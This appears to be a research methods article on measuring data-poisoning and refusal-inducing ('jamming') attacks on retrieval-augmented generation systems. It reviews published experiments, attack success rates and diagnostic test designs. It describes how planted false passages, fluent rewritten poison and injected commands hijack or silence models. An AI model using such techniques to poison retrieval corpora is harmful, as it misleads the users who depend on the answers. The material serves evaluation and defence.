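The system used Llama 3.1 8B, compressed to 4 bits per weight so it could run on a computer with 8 GB of memory. For each question, it retrieved three passages from a pool of 19,597 evidence sentences from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, and ten passages that Fasolino wrote. Some of the 49 questions were repeats, so only 37 were distinct. The prompt included instructions to use only the context and to reply "Not enough information" if the context was insufficient.

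Fasolino altered passages after retrieval, so the retriever couldn't keep the false text out. The experiment produced 1,911 answers, of which 1,323 came from runs that requested an alteration. The other 588 came from four sets of control runs, including these three:

| Context | Correct | Abstained |
|---|---|---|
| None (closed-book) | 83.7% | 0% |
| Three retrieved passages, unaltered | 77.6% | 12.2% |
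| Three true but off-topic passages | 0% | 100% |

The model answered most questions correctly from memory, but it abstained in all 147 runs with off-topic passages. With the normal retrieved passages, it also missed eight questions that it had answered correctly from memory. For example, it answered "San Francisco 49ers" from memory when asked which team Kaepernick played for, but "Not enough information" when given the passages. High accuracy from memory therefore doesn't show that a model will use its knowledge when the prompt tells it not to.

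Fasolino concludes that the model obeyed the instruction absolutely. That is the most likely explanation, but the closed-book prompt both removed the passages and allowed the model to use its own knowledge. Testers can separate the effects of these two changes by adding a run with off-topic passages and permission to use prior knowledge.

### Requested and applied corruption

Fasolino used three rules to alter passages. One replaced names with others of the same type, one changed numbers, and one inserted a negation. But a rule could alter a passage only if it found something suitable to change. The table shows how often each rule altered the full number of passages requested:

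| Rule | One requested | Two requested | Three requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name swap | 52% | 40% | 29% |
| Number swap | 41% | 18% | 6% |
| Negation | 57% | 44% | 37% |

In 418 of the 1,323 runs, nearly a third, the rule changed nothing. A tester who counted these as attacks would credit the model with resisting poison that didn't exist. Fasolino therefore grouped the results by the number of passages actually altered:

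| Passages altered | Runs | Abstained | Repeated the false value | Fooled (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 418 | 31.3% | 0% | 0.4% (0.0–1.3) |
| 1 | 511 | 34.8% | 10.8% | 35.7% (25.0–47.6) |
| 2 | 289 | 46.0% | 23.5% | 54.0% (40.1–66.5) |
| 3 | 105 | 62.9% | 15.2% | 72.0% (51.5–92.0) |

"Fooled" means the model answered correctly with clean passages but not with altered ones. This includes abstentions, so it measures lost correct answers rather than hijacks. The rate at which the model repeated the false value is closer to an attack success rate. With three altered passages, the model lost most of its correct answers but seldom repeated the false value.

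The rows also contain different mixes of questions. When no passage was altered, the model abstained in 31.3% of runs, compared with 12.2% in the clean control, even though the context was clean in both. The rules probably found less to change in short or unhelpful passages, which also made the questions harder to answer. Each question made up the same share of runs in the main experiment and the control. If the model treated clean passages alike in both, it would have abstained in about 3% of the runs with alterations had their passages been left clean. It abstained in about 42% of them, so the corruption increased abstention much more than the table suggests.

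The fall in repetition from 23.5% to 15.2% is harder to interpret. Fasolino suggests that refusals replaced answers once every passage was corrupt. Repetition fell from 38% to 14% for name swaps but rose from 32% to 100% for number swaps, although only about nine runs had three altered numbers. The average was also lowered by negations, which the model hardly ever repeated and which made up about half of the runs with three altered passages.

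An alteration also didn't have to affect the fact being asked about. For example, changing a number in a passage about the Eiffel Tower doesn't necessarily contradict the tower's location. So when the model still answered correctly, the altered passages may sometimes have contained no false evidence about the answer. A tester should check that each altered passage supports the wrong answer, not just that its text changed.

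### Refusals that repeat the poison

In 57.6% of the answers that repeated a false value, the model then declined to commit, saying that the context was insufficient. That is 80 of 139 answers, calculated from the study's percentages.

When asked about the bridge, a model might answer, "The passage gives 1947, but there is not enough information to confirm this." Substring matching could count this answer as a hijack, while a search for refusal phrases could count it as an abstention. The answer shows the user the false date without confirming it. A separate label for such answers would keep them from inflating either count.

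Abstention is also an unreliable sign of poisoning. It became more common as corruption increased, but off-topic passages caused it every time. An increase in refusals may mean that the collection is poisoned, or just that the retriever is returning useless passages.

### What Fasolino withdrew

The study replaces an earlier version with a serious error in its baseline. That version calculated the number of passages to alter as:

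m = max(1, ⌊k × p⌋)

Here p is the requested share of corrupted passages and k is three. The formula never gives zero, so the supposedly clean baseline had one passage marked for corruption. At that level, the model gave 115 correct answers in the clean runs and 102 in the others. A reviewer thought the gap was too large to be random and asked for an error check. The new version has a true zero-corruption control, where the counts were 115 and 114.

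Fasolino withdrew the old baseline and three claims that relied on the earlier analysis:

- The headline fall in accuracy from 77.9% to 43.5% mixed a difference between two sets of runs with the effect of more corruption.
- The ranking of name swaps as the most damaging rule and negations as the least had no firm support. The rules altered different numbers of passages, and the new confidence intervals for every pairwise difference included zero.
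- The apparent fall in unsupported answers, from 28.9% to 12.2%, came from a measure that counted abstentions as supported. Among answers that committed to a claim, the rate fell only from 33.1% to 25.4%.

Every run used three passages, so Fasolino also withdrew the advice to retrieve more. The corrected results still cover only one small model and 37 questions about mostly well-known facts, and nobody checked the automatic scoring against human judgement.

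### The refusing models in *PIDP-Attack*

Wang and colleagues used a similar prompt, with "I don't know" as the default reply, but Llama 3.1 8B still gave PoisonedRAG's target answer on 92% of NQ questions, 98% of HotpotQA questions and 85% of MS-MARCO questions. Fasolino tested a compressed version of the same model.

The quality of the poison probably explains much of this contrast. PoisonedRAG's passages are written to answer the question, so a model that follows the prompt can answer from them instead of declining. Fasolino's automatic edits could leave contradictions or miss the relevant fact. An instruction to use only the context can therefore block poorly edited passages but make a model more likely to repeat the false answer in well-written ones. A low ASR with edited passages doesn't show that the same prompt would stop passages written to answer the question.

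Wang and colleagues also mention models that refused under every attack, with an ASR of about zero. They call these models "safety-aligned or guard-style" but leave them out of the results table. Without the models' names and their refusal rates on clean passages, readers can't tell whether the attacks caused the refusals. Guard models usually classify text as safe or unsafe instead of answering questions, so such a model would score zero whatever the passages contained.

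If these models also refused under PoisonedRAG, resistance to injected commands can't fully explain the refusals, because that attack doesn't alter the query. The refusals may have come from the "I don't know" instruction, safety training, or a general reluctance to answer. Running the same models on clean passages, with and without permission to decline, would help identify the cause.

One of the paper's other tests comes close to measuring obedience to the command alone. It altered the query but planted no poison, and counted a success if the response contained the target answer or a keyword from the attacker's question. On MS-MARCO, Qwen2-7B scored 96% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 2%. But the attacker's question for that dataset asked for the date of Groundhog Day, and a model that obeyed the command by replying "February 2" would have counted as a failure because that answer contains no keyword.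 The gap may partly reflect how briefly each model answers.

### When the attacker wants a refusal

Suppose the bridge assistant answers "1937" when given clean passages and "I don't know" after an attacker plants a document. The attack failed if the attacker wanted the assistant to say "1947", but succeeded if the attacker wanted to hide the opening date.

Shafran and colleagues call this jamming. A business might use it to keep bad reviews out of an AI-generated summary. Refusals are common and users can't fact-check them, so they may attract less attention than false answers. Xu and colleagues classify jamming as an attack on availability rather than integrity, and put attempts to cause lasting refusals across a whole topic in the same category.

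Shafran and colleagues count a question as jammed if the system answers it without the planted document but doesn't answer it once the document is added. They leave out questions that the clean system failed to answer. ASR doesn't measure jamming, since the attacker needs no target answer.

They tested six small open-weight models on 100 questions each from NQ and MS-MARCO. Each model saw five passages, and the retriever returned the single planted document more than 97% of the time. For Llama-2-7B on NQ with one of the two retrievers, the jamming rate depended on both the document and the reason for refusing that it aimed to produce:

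| Intended reason for refusing | Command | Optimised string | Text written by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not enough information | 90% | 60% | 40% |
| Harmful content | 84% | 72% | 29% |
| False or misleading content | 34% | 72% | 29% |

The text written by GPT-4 usually contained no command and could, for instance, claim that the details were uncertain. Writing text with GPT-4 was the weakest of the three methods overall, but it shows that ordinary prose can turn an answer into a refusal even when most of the context is clean. The system prompt may have made this easier, because it told the models to say "I don't know" if they couldn't answer.

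Documents optimised against the small models jammed at most 13% of questions on eight larger or proprietary models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Attacks optimised directly against three of the proprietary models did better on some, jamming three of ten questions each for GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and one of ten for GPT-4o. Ten questions are too few to estimate a rate reliably, and all of these models are now about two years old.

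Of three small models, Llama-2-7B ranked as the most trustworthy on one safety benchmark but was the most vulnerable to jamming. Three models are too few to establish a general pattern, but the result makes sense if the benchmark rewards caution and the attack exploits that caution. For the same reason, switching to a model that refuses more often may lower the attack success rate but make denial of service easier.

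A tester should therefore report the jamming rate alongside the ASR. Many of the correct answers lost in Lee and Kim's forced-exposure test became abstentions, which an attacker who wanted refusals would count as successes. Losing a useful clean passage can also cause a refusal, but Shafran and colleagues checked for this and found that the jamming came from the content of their documents and not only from that loss.

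## Checking whether other passages outweighed the poison

If the poison works alone in a forced-exposure test but fails beside clean passages, the attack is dilution-limited. The evaluator still has to find out which property of the clean passages protected the model.

### Separating the effects of k

Raising k is the easiest way to add passages, but it changes several things at once, any of which could lower the hijack rate. The prompt gets longer and may gain poison as well as clean text. The new passages may state the correct answer or have nothing to do with the question. They also change where the poison appears in the prompt.

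The dilution-limited assistant in the invented example gave the target answer on 85 of 100 questions when it saw one poisoned passage alone, and on 10 when it also saw four clean ones. Suppose all four stated the correct answer. Two more contexts, also with five passages and the same total length, help to explain the drop:

| Context | Target answer |
|---|---|
| One poisoned passage alone | 85 of 100 |
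| One poisoned, four off-topic | 80 of 100 |
| One poisoned, one correct, three off-topic | 52 of 100 |
| One poisoned, four correct | 10 of 100 |

The off-topic passages lengthen the prompt without contradicting the poison, and they prevent only 5 hijacks. Replacing one of them with a passage that gives 1937 prevents another 28, even though k, m and the prompt length stay the same. Three more correct passages prevent a further 42. This assistant's protection therefore depends mostly on correct evidence, and it would lose most of it on topics where the collection has none. If the off-topic passages alone had cut the number of hijacks to 15, length or distraction would be the better explanation.

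Padding can also lower the hijack rate by making the model decline to answer, as off-topic passages did in Fasolino's experiment, so the evaluator should count abstentions separately. To test the effect of order, the evaluator can repeat each context with the poison first, in the middle and last. The evaluator should match context length in tokens, since two sets of five passages can differ greatly in length.

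A clean passage can also disagree with the recorded answer without being wrong. Pedestrians first crossed the Golden Gate Bridge on 27 May 1937 and cars followed a day later, so two accurate passages may give different opening days. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025) separates conflicts caused by ambiguous questions, where several answers are valid, from conflicts caused by incorrect documents. A dilution test needs questions with one valid answer, because otherwise the evaluator may score a reasonable answer as drift and conclude that the clean passages confused the model.

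### Why success can rise and then fall with k

When the retriever chooses the passages, a larger k affects the two parts of the attack success rate (ASR) in opposite directions. Exposure can only grow, because the ten highest-ranked passages include the five highest-ranked ones. The success rate among exposed questions tends to fall once most of the new passages are clean. These invented figures, which leave out the small background rate, show the result for five planted passages:

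| k | Questions exposed | Target answer when exposed | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 95% | 57% |
| 3 | 80% | 92% | 74% |
| 5 | 90% | 85% | 77% |
| 10 | 96% | 65% | 62% |
| 20 | 98% | 45% | 44% |

Up to k = 5, the attack gains more from newly exposed questions than it loses to clean text. Beyond that, nearly every question is already exposed, so the losses exceed the gains.

Since m can't exceed n, five planted passages can fill the whole context up to k = 5, but at most half of it at k = 10 and a quarter at k = 20. If the retriever ranks all the poison first, the ASR starts high, with no initial rise, and falls once k exceeds n.

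Zou and colleagues found roughly this when they varied k for PoisonedRAG with five planted passages. The attack success rate was high up to k = 5 and fell beyond it. At every k above five, almost all the planted passages were in the context, so raising k mainly added clean passages. That makes the results above k = 5 a fair test of dilution, although the prompt also got longer and they did not separate correct passages from irrelevant ones.

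The turning point is at five because the attacker planted five passages, not because of a property of the models. When Zou and colleagues kept k at five and planted more than five passages, the ASR stayed high. Dilution may therefore appear to protect a system that shows the model ten passages when five are planted, yet the same system may fail when ten are planted.

### The sweep in *PIDP-Attack*

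Wang and colleagues illustrate dilution with the fall in ASR from 97% at k = 5 to 82% at k = 10 for Qwen2.5-7B on MS-MARCO, in runs with five planted passages. Lost exposure can't explain the fall, because raising k to ten removes none of the poisoned passages retrieved at k = 5. Those averaged 4.2 of the five, so at most 0.8 poisoned passages per question remained to be added, and at least 4.2 of the five extra passages were clean on average. Something about those extra passages, or about the longer prompt, made the attack less effective.

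Each rate comes from 100 answers, so 97% is compatible with a true rate of about 92% to 99%, and 82% with about 73% to 88%. If the two sets of answers are treated as independent, the 15-point fall has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7 to 24 points. If both runs used the same questions, as the fixed random seed suggests, comparing the paired answers in the released logs would give a better estimate.

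The fall is therefore probably real, but the usual effect may be smaller than 15 points. Wang and colleagues chose this example from nine combinations of model and dataset, and report a decline only for some models. All 100 answers also share one target question (the date of Groundhog Day) and the same five planted passages. The interval covers variation between user questions, but the effect could be quite different for another false claim.

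The clean passages may also have weakened the attack without contradicting the false date. The attack adds the Groundhog Day question to whatever the user asked, so the retriever can return clean passages about either question. Some may have given the correct date, 2 February. Others may have helped the model answer the user's original question instead of the attacker's, which Wang and colleagues say it often did when the attack failed. A tester could separate these cases by checking whether the answers from failed attacks addressed Groundhog Day.

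Wang and colleagues warn against relying on k alone as a defence. A larger k may dilute the poison, but it also brings more untrusted text into the prompt, and on a poorly covered topic much of that text may come from the attacker.

### Adding correct passages to the collection

Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, varied the amount of truthful text directly. They tested 13 attacks on five question sets, then repeated the tests on two expanded versions of each collection. The medium version added five texts supporting the correct answer to each target question, and the large version added thirty. GPT-4o-mini wrote these texts, answered each question with five passages as context, and judged the answers.

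In the original NQ collection, most questions had only one passage supporting the correct answer among the top five. The additions raised accuracy on NQ from 82% to 98% when there was no attack, and sharply reduced the success of almost every attack. The table gives the ASR on NQ for five attacks that aim at a specific false answer, and the brackets show the average number of poisoned passages in the context. Those averages are derived from the published retrieval scores, which are high enough to show that each attack planted five passages.

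| Attack | Original | Five correct texts added | Thirty added |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 62% (4.80) | 11% (2.40) | 3% (0.95) |
| PoisonedRAG, white-box | 64% (4.80) | 15% (2.65) | 5% (1.20) |
| AGGD | 51% (3.90) | 4% (1.00) | 0% (0.35) |
| CorruptRAG, template version | 89% (4.30) | 14% (0.35) | 0% (0.00) |
| CorruptRAG, fluent version | 88% (4.75) | 50% (2.00) | 20% (0.85) |

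AGGD uses access to the retriever to make its passages rank higher. The two versions of CorruptRAG make similar claims, one in a fixed template and the other in prose that a language model rewrote to resemble ordinary reference text. Another attack, which plants commands and also uses access to the retriever, fell from 97% to 14% and then 10%. Attacks that aim to cause refusals fell at least as sharply. The strongest of the three jamming methods on NQ fell from 87% to 5% and then 4%.

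The fluent version of CorruptRAG held up best. Across the five question sets, its attack success rate was 88% to 99% on the original collections, 47% to 66% on the medium ones and 12% to 44% on the large ones. For black-box PoisonedRAG, the corresponding ranges were 62% to 91%, 11% to 35% and 3% to 11%.

This comparison may be somewhat unfair to PoisonedRAG. Several of the benchmark's researchers also designed CorruptRAG, and the benchmark used GPT-4o-mini to write the PoisonedRAG passages. When the researchers used GPT-4.1 instead, PoisonedRAG's ASR on the original NQ collection rose from 62% to 84%. They report this check only for that collection, so it is unclear how well the GPT-4.1 passages would have worked after the expansions.

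### Displacement and dilution in the expanded collections

The number of poisoned passages in the context fell along with the ASR, so the benchmark does not separate displacement from dilution. The averages still limit how much each can explain. With at most five poisoned passages per context, an average of 2.40 means that at least 48% of questions, and possibly all, had at least one poisoned passage in the context.

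Black-box PoisonedRAG had an ASR of 11% on the medium NQ collection, where at least 48% of questions were exposed, so it succeeded on at most 23% of exposed questions, compared with at least 62% on the original collection. Poison that reached the model was much less effective on the medium collection, so lost exposure can't fully explain the lower ASR.

The template version of CorruptRAG shows the opposite pattern. On the medium collection, an average of 0.35 poisoned passages were retrieved per question, so at most 35% of questions were exposed. Even if the attack had succeeded on all of them, the ASR would have fallen from 89% to 35%, so displacement accounts for at least 54 of the 75 points lost. The attack may still have been highly effective after retrieval, because it succeeded on at least 40% of exposed questions. On the large collection, the poisoned passages almost never reached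 the model.

The averages for the fluent version fit either explanation. Exposure on the medium collection was between 50% and 100%, so success after exposure was also in that range.

Even where dilution clearly played a part, each correct text that replaced a poisoned one both added support for the correct answer and removed support for the false one. A forced test could separate these two effects by keeping two poisoned passages and switching the other three between correct and off-topic text.

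The experiment by Zhang and colleagues also exaggerates how much ordinary documents would displace the poison. They put the target question at the start of every correct text to make it rank higher, as PoisonedRAG does with its poison, but encyclopaedia articles don't normally open with the user's question. Zhang and colleagues suggest that adding correct material to a collection provides a simple layer of defence. That is plausible, but the size of the effect here depends on knowing the attacked questions in advance and writing texts to match them.

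A lower ASR also didn't always mean that the correct answer had returned. Under black-box PoisonedRAG on MS-MARCO, the answers divided as follows:

| Collection | Correct | Target answer | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6% | 81% | 13% |
| Five correct texts added | 34% | 30% | 36% |
| Thirty added | 68% | 8% | 24% |

The medium expansion cut hijacks by 51 points but restored only 28 points of correct answers. The other 23 points went to answers that matched neither the correct answer nor the poisoned one.

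### Whether the majority wins

Wang and colleagues describe poison in long contexts as outvoted or diluted. If a model really counted votes, a false claim would need more passages than the truth. The forced test by Zou and colleagues, which set the number of poisoned passages among five, allows a rough check. The table compares their results for black-box PoisonedRAG with three simple rules:

| Poisoned passages among five | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
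|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: majority of all five | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Rule: share of all five | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
| Rule: share of relevant passages, one correct | 50% | 67% | 75% | 80% | 100% |
| ASR on NQ | 48% | 76% | 84% | 90% | 100% |
| ASR on HotpotQA | 54% | 64% | 78% | 88% | 100% |
| ASR on MS-MARCO | 44% | 65% | 84% | 93% | 99% |

A strict majority rule fits the results poorly, since two poisoned passages out of five succeeded on about two thirds of questions or more. The closest-fitting rule ignores off-topic passages and assumes that one clean passage states the correct answer until poisoned passages fill the context. Under that rule, a single poisoned passage is weighed against one correct passage and determines the answer about half the time.

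The assumption of one correct passage comes from Zhang and colleagues' count on NQ, which used the same retriever but different questions. It may not hold for the other two datasets, and HotpotQA questions often need more than one passage. The correct passage may also have dropped out of the retrieved set as poisoned passages were added, which would help explain why the ASR is higher than the rule predicts at three and four poisoned passages. The fit is only suggestive, but it shows why a tester should count the passages that address the answer, not just the clean ones.

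The benchmark's own tests of k support this. On the original NQ collection, Zhang and colleagues found most attacks highly effective regardless of k, because the extra passages were mostly irrelevant. On the expanded collections, a larger k brought in more poison but also more correct texts, and most attacks did not become more effective. The exceptions were the two versions of CorruptRAG, which did better with a larger k on the medium NQ collection. However, Zou and colleagues found that PoisonedRAG weakened on NQ above k = 5. Irrelevant passages may weaken an attack somewhat, or some of the added passages may have contained the answer.

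Relevant passages also differ in how much they influence the answer. On the medium NQ collection, black-box PoisonedRAG had slightly more poison in the average context than the fluent version of CorruptRAG (2.40 passages against 2.00), but its ASR was 11%, compared with 50% for the fluent version. Differences in how the poison was spread across questions could explain some of this gap, but probably not all, since the fluent version also did better on the original collection with almost the same amount of poison. Repeating a passage doesn't reliably increase its influence. In Lee and Kim's test, six near-identical copies produced far fewer hijacks than six varied passages.

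Korn (2026), in *Architecture Matters*, found a similar effect of wording with a newer model, GPT-5-mini. With one planted passage and ten retrieved, the fluent CorruptRAG text produced the target answer on 81.9% of the NQ questions that a standard system had answered correctly without poison. Once retrieved, it was more persuasive than a plainly written false passage, and this explained most of its overall advantage in three of the four system designs tested. The number of planted passages can't explain the difference, because both attacks planted one.

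However, the 81.9% doesn't show that one false passage routinely outweighs nine truthful ones. Korn selected questions for which at least one of the ten clean passages contained the answer, so many of the others may have been irrelevant. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* reports that CorruptRAG's ASR stayed about the same as the number of retrieved passages rose from 5 to 30, but most of the extra 25 may also have been irrelevant.

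Another design Korn tested comes closer to an actual vote. It gives each of the ten passages to a separate copy of the model, lets the copies debate, and has another copy write the final answer. It gave no answer to 41.4% of questions even without poison, perhaps because most copies held a passage that didn't address the question. Korn's version also differs from the original design in ways that may have hurt it. A design that uses code to search all the text on a topic did much better, with an ASR of 24.4% and about the same clean accuracy as the standard system. It had access to more correct evidence and also processed it differently, so the comparison can't show which difference helped.

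### Relevance and position

A passage might also determine the answer because it looks like the most direct reply to the question. In the black-box version of PoisonedRAG, each false passage opens with the question, while in the white-box version it opens with a string optimised for the retriever. With one poisoned passage among five, the black-box version had the higher ASR on all three datasets: 48% against 40% on NQ, 54% against 51% on HotpotQA, and 44% against 35% on MS-MARCO. Zou and colleagues suggest that repeating the question may influence the generator as well as the retriever. They also suspect that the optimised strings slightly damage the text's meaning. With about 100 questions per dataset, each gap could also be due to chance. A cleaner test would add the question to the correct passages, the poisoned ones, both or neither, and leave everything else unchanged.

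The effect of position is even less certain. Hu and colleagues reported that order hardly affected the answer, but their model saw only three chunks. With ten or thirty passages, the poison can be much further from the question. Wang and colleagues' prompt puts the question after the passages. If their software pasted the passages in rank order, raising k from five to ten put mostly clean text between the highest-ranked poison and the question. Position could then explain some of the fall from 97% to 82%. Running the same ten-passage prompts with the passages in reverse order would test this without changing their number, content or total length.

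## Assigning a failed attack to a regime

The log of a failed attack can show that the poison reached the model, but it rarely shows why the model then gave a different answer. In *What Would Fix This RAG Failure?*, Du (2026) tested how much can be learned from the record of a wrong answer when no attacker is involved. Du took 1,190 questions that a small model, Qwen3-4B, had answered wrongly from retrieved passages, and reran each one with unhelpful passages removed. For the 600 questions where evidence was missing, Du also ran one version with that evidence added and one with both changes. Classifiers trained on the original question, context and answer predicted the full pattern of results for 63.7% of questions, slightly below the 64.6% they would have scored by always guessing that nothing would help.

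A tester who planted the poison has more information than was available to Du's classifiers, but still has to change the context and see when the target answer comes back.

### The runs

Every run below uses the same questions, model version, settings and scoring. The runs with forced contexts should reuse the poisoned passages the retriever returned for each question, or the planted passages if it returned none.

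| Run | Result to look for | Points to | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean corpus | Target answer already appears | Background rate, not the attack | Ambiguous question, accidental text match |
| Closed-book | Correct mainly where the attack failed | Generation limit (prior knowledge) | Familiar topics also have better clean passages |
| Natural attack, contexts logged | No poison in the prompt | Retrieval limit | Poison missing from the live index |
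| Poison alone | Target answer still rare | Generation limit | Badly made poison, missed paraphrases |
| Poison plus correct-answer passages | Target answer rarer than with poison alone | Dilution limit | Longer prompt, different position |
| Poison plus off-topic passages, same length | Target answer as rare as with correct passages | Length or distraction | Refusals, or a hidden correct answer in the padding |
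| Poison alone, refusal instruction removed | Target answer becomes common | Generation limit (instructions) | The model guesses because it can't decline |

The clean run comes first because it identifies questions that can't be used to measure the attack. If the model already answers "1947" for the bridge, the same answer after poisoning is no evidence of a hijack. The clean run also gives the normal rate of refusals, which the tester needs to interpret refusals in later runs.

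Closed-book results need the poison-alone run beside them, because a model often knows the same facts that the collection covers well.

The last run should remove the option to decline and change nothing else. If the tester also lets the model use its own knowledge, the two changes may cancel out, because removing the option makes the false answer more likely and allowing that knowledge makes the correct one more likely. The tester can try that permission in a separate repeat.

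The off-topic run matters because edits to the evidence also change the prompt's length. In one of Du's samples, adding evidence lengthened the prompt by about 57 tokens and removing passages shortened it by about 451. Du therefore compared each edit with a sham edit of the same length in the same position. The content of the passages mattered even with length and position held constant. Adding real evidence fixed 22.3 percentage points more failures than adding sham evidence, and removing unhelpful passages fixed 10.1 points more than replacing them with similar-length text.

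After these runs, the tester can check the limits in order and label each question on which the natural attack failed. The question is retrieval-limited if no poison reached the model, and generation-limited if the poison fails even when it is the only context. Otherwise it is dilution-limited, provided the off-topic run rules out context length as the cause.

These labels apply only to the model tested. Du repeated the experiment with four small models and compared them in pairs. The two models in a pair responded the same way to the edits on only 54% to 69% of the missing-evidence questions that both had answered wrongly. Failures can also disappear without any edit. Of the 1,200 failures that Du selected, 10 did not recur in a rerun. A tester should therefore repeat the natural attack before diagnosing it, especially if the model samples its answers at random.

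Fixed contexts are also unsuitable for an agent that searches several times before answering. *When Failures Propagate* (2026) points out that changing an early retrieval can change the questions the agent asks later. The tester has to let the agent continue from the altered step and log every later context, because pasting the original passages back in would hide those changes.

### A worked example

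Lee and Kim's results for Qwen2.5-72B with the E5 retriever show how far published figures can take this procedure. At least one poisoned passage reached the model on 91.9% of questions, and the model gave the target answer on 17.6%. Ignoring the 1.2% of target answers in the clean run, the questions divide as follows:

| Result of the attack | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| No poison reached the model | 8.1% |
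| Poison reached the model, but it gave another answer or declined | 74.3% |
| Target answer | 17.6% |

Retrieval failures therefore account for about 8 points of the shortfall from 100%, and the other 74 or so arose after exposure. The published runs don't show how much of those 74 points is due to prior knowledge, refusal or dilution. Forced exposure doesn't separate these causes either, because it always includes two passages with the correct answer and its prompt still allows the reply "Unknown".

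The missing run is poison alone. Two invented results show how much depends on it:

| Target answer with poison alone | Retrieval losses | Generation losses | Dilution losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 8 points | 55 points | 19 points |
| 80% | 8 points | 18 points | 56 points |

The generation losses are the exposed share multiplied by the failure rate with poison alone, such as 91.9 × 0.60 = 55. The dilution losses are the rest of the 74 points. This calculation assumes that poison alone fails as often on the exposed questions as on the full set. A tester with the logs wouldn't need this assumption. Both rows are consistent with everything Lee and Kim published.

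Dilution was possible on most questions. Passages supporting the correct answer reached the top ten on 90.2% of questions, so at least 82% of questions had both correct and poisoned passages in the context. But the correct passages may not have affected the answer. The model might have answered correctly from its training, or declined to answer whatever the passages contained.

A closed-book run and a repeat of the poison-alone run without the "Unknown" example would help divide the generation losses further. Some of those losses probably came from the poison itself, since not all of the planted passages clearly supported the target. Strict scoring is a less likely explanation, because when Lee and Kim tried a more lenient rule, the rates at which initially correct answers turned into each kind of failure changed by at most 2 points.

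An attacker with perfect retrieval would gain much less than the 8 points of retrieval losses. The model gave the target answer on about 19% of exposed questions (17.6 ÷ 91.9). At the same rate on the remaining questions, full exposure would raise the hijack rate by only about 1.5 points. Lee and Kim's other retrieval pipeline, which reranks passages with a model called ColBERT, comes close to testing this. It exposed 100% of questions, and Qwen2.5-72B's hijack rate was 17.7%. The clean passages differed too, so the comparison isn't exact, but better retrieval alone clearly didn't help the attack much.

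Perfect retrieval would add the full 8 points only if the model gave the target answer every time the poison was in its context. The gain would be smaller if the other limits still applied.

### Why the shares depend on the order

The same problem arises with any two limits that protect the same questions. These invented figures give the number of target answers on 100 questions, all of them exposed to poison:

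| | Refusal instruction kept | Refusal instruction removed |
|---|---|---|
| Clean passages kept | 10 | 20 |
| Clean passages removed | 30 | 90 |

Removing both limits adds 80 hijacks. If the tester removes the clean passages first, that step adds 20 and removing the instruction adds the other 60. If the tester removes the instruction first, that step adds 10 and removing the clean passages adds the other 70. With the same four measurements, the attack looks mainly generation-limited in the first order and mainly dilution-limited in the second.

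This happens because the two limits overlap. Removing only the clean passages adds 20 hijacks and removing only the instruction adds 10, which leaves 50 that appear only when both are gone. A tester who removes the limits one at a time will credit those 50 to whichever is removed last. The labelling rule above has a similar bias, because it assigns a question to the generation limit whenever the poison fails on its own, even if clean passages would also have stopped the attack.

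Averaging over the possible orders, which gives the Shapley value, would assign 45 hijacks to the clean passages and 35 to the instruction. The Shapley value treats the limits evenly, but it is a convention for sharing credit and doesn't predict the effect of removing one limit. A tester should publish all four cells so that readers can see the effect of each change. Three limits would give eight cells and six possible orders.

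Du's data include cases of this overlap. Among 600 failures with missing evidence, only both edits together fixed 89, while either edit alone fixed 25. One question was where the creator of the television programme *Call for Help* works. Qwen3-4B answered "LockerGnome" at first and again with the missing evidence added. With the unhelpful passages removed, it answered "TechTV". It gave the correct answer, "TWiT.tv", only after both edits.

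An average across questions can hide such cases. The interaction between two edits is the effect of making both minus the sum of their separate effects. It is positive for a question that needs both edits and negative for one that either edit alone can fix, so the two kinds offset each other in the average. When Du reran 180 questions five times in each of the four versions, the confidence interval for the average interaction included zero. The tester should therefore report the number of questions with each pattern as well as the average.

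### Paired comparisons and confidence intervals

Because every run uses the same questions, the tester can compare the model's answers to each question across runs. Suppose the model gives the target answer on 30 of 100 questions with poison and off-topic passages, and on 20 with poison and correct passages. If the tester treats these as separate samples, the difference is 10 points with a 95% confidence interval from about −2 to 22, which doesn't settle whether the correct passages had any effect.

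Now suppose the paired answers show that 12 questions changed from the target answer to something else, and 2 changed in the other direction. Let b be the larger count, c the smaller and N the number of questions. The difference is (b − c)/N, and its standard error is approximately:

√(b + c − (b − c)²/N) / N

This gives an interval from about 3 to 17 points, so the correct passages probably reduced hijacks. Pairing helps because most questions gave the same result in both runs and so add no noise to the difference.

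A bootstrap gives similar intervals without this formula. Software randomly draws a new set of questions from the original set, allowing repeats, and recalculates the difference. It does this thousands of times. Whenever it draws a question, it must include all of that question's answers. Lee and Kim used 5,000 draws and got an interval of 16.2% to 19.0% for the 17.6% hijack rate.

These intervals are too narrow if many answers share one target question. Suppose a tester asks ten versions of each of ten questions. If r is the number of versions per question and ρ is the correlation between their results, the 100 answers carry about as much information as this many independent ones:

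100 / (1 + (r − 1) × ρ)

With ρ = 0.5, that is about 18. The bootstrap should then draw each target question with all its versions. This wouldn't help with *PIDP-Attack*, which used only one target question per dataset.

The hijack rate can also depend on the type of question. Under forced exposure, GPT-4o-mini's rate was 22.2% on Lee and Kim's main questions but 36.3% on TriviaQA. Llama-3.1-70B's rate barely changed, at 17.4% and 18.0%. A tester who uses several kinds of questions should also report the results for each kind separately, since one kind may be mostly dilution-limited and another mostly generation-limited.

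### What passage-attribution tools add

Attribution tools estimate which passages influenced an answer, so they might offer a quicker way to assign a failed attack to a regime. *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) uses the model's attention weights, which are internal numbers that determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. It averages the five highest weights in each passage and repeats this on 30 random subsets of the context, because attention spreads out when several passages support the same answer.

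AttnTrace was tested on PoisonedRAG with Llama-3.1-8B, using five poisoned passages per question and 50 retrieved passages. Of the five passages it picked out for each question, 96% were poisoned on NQ, 95% on HotpotQA and 89% on MS-MARCO. In another NQ test with three poisoned passages, removing the five it picked cut the attack success rate from 49% to 4%, compared with 6% with no attack.

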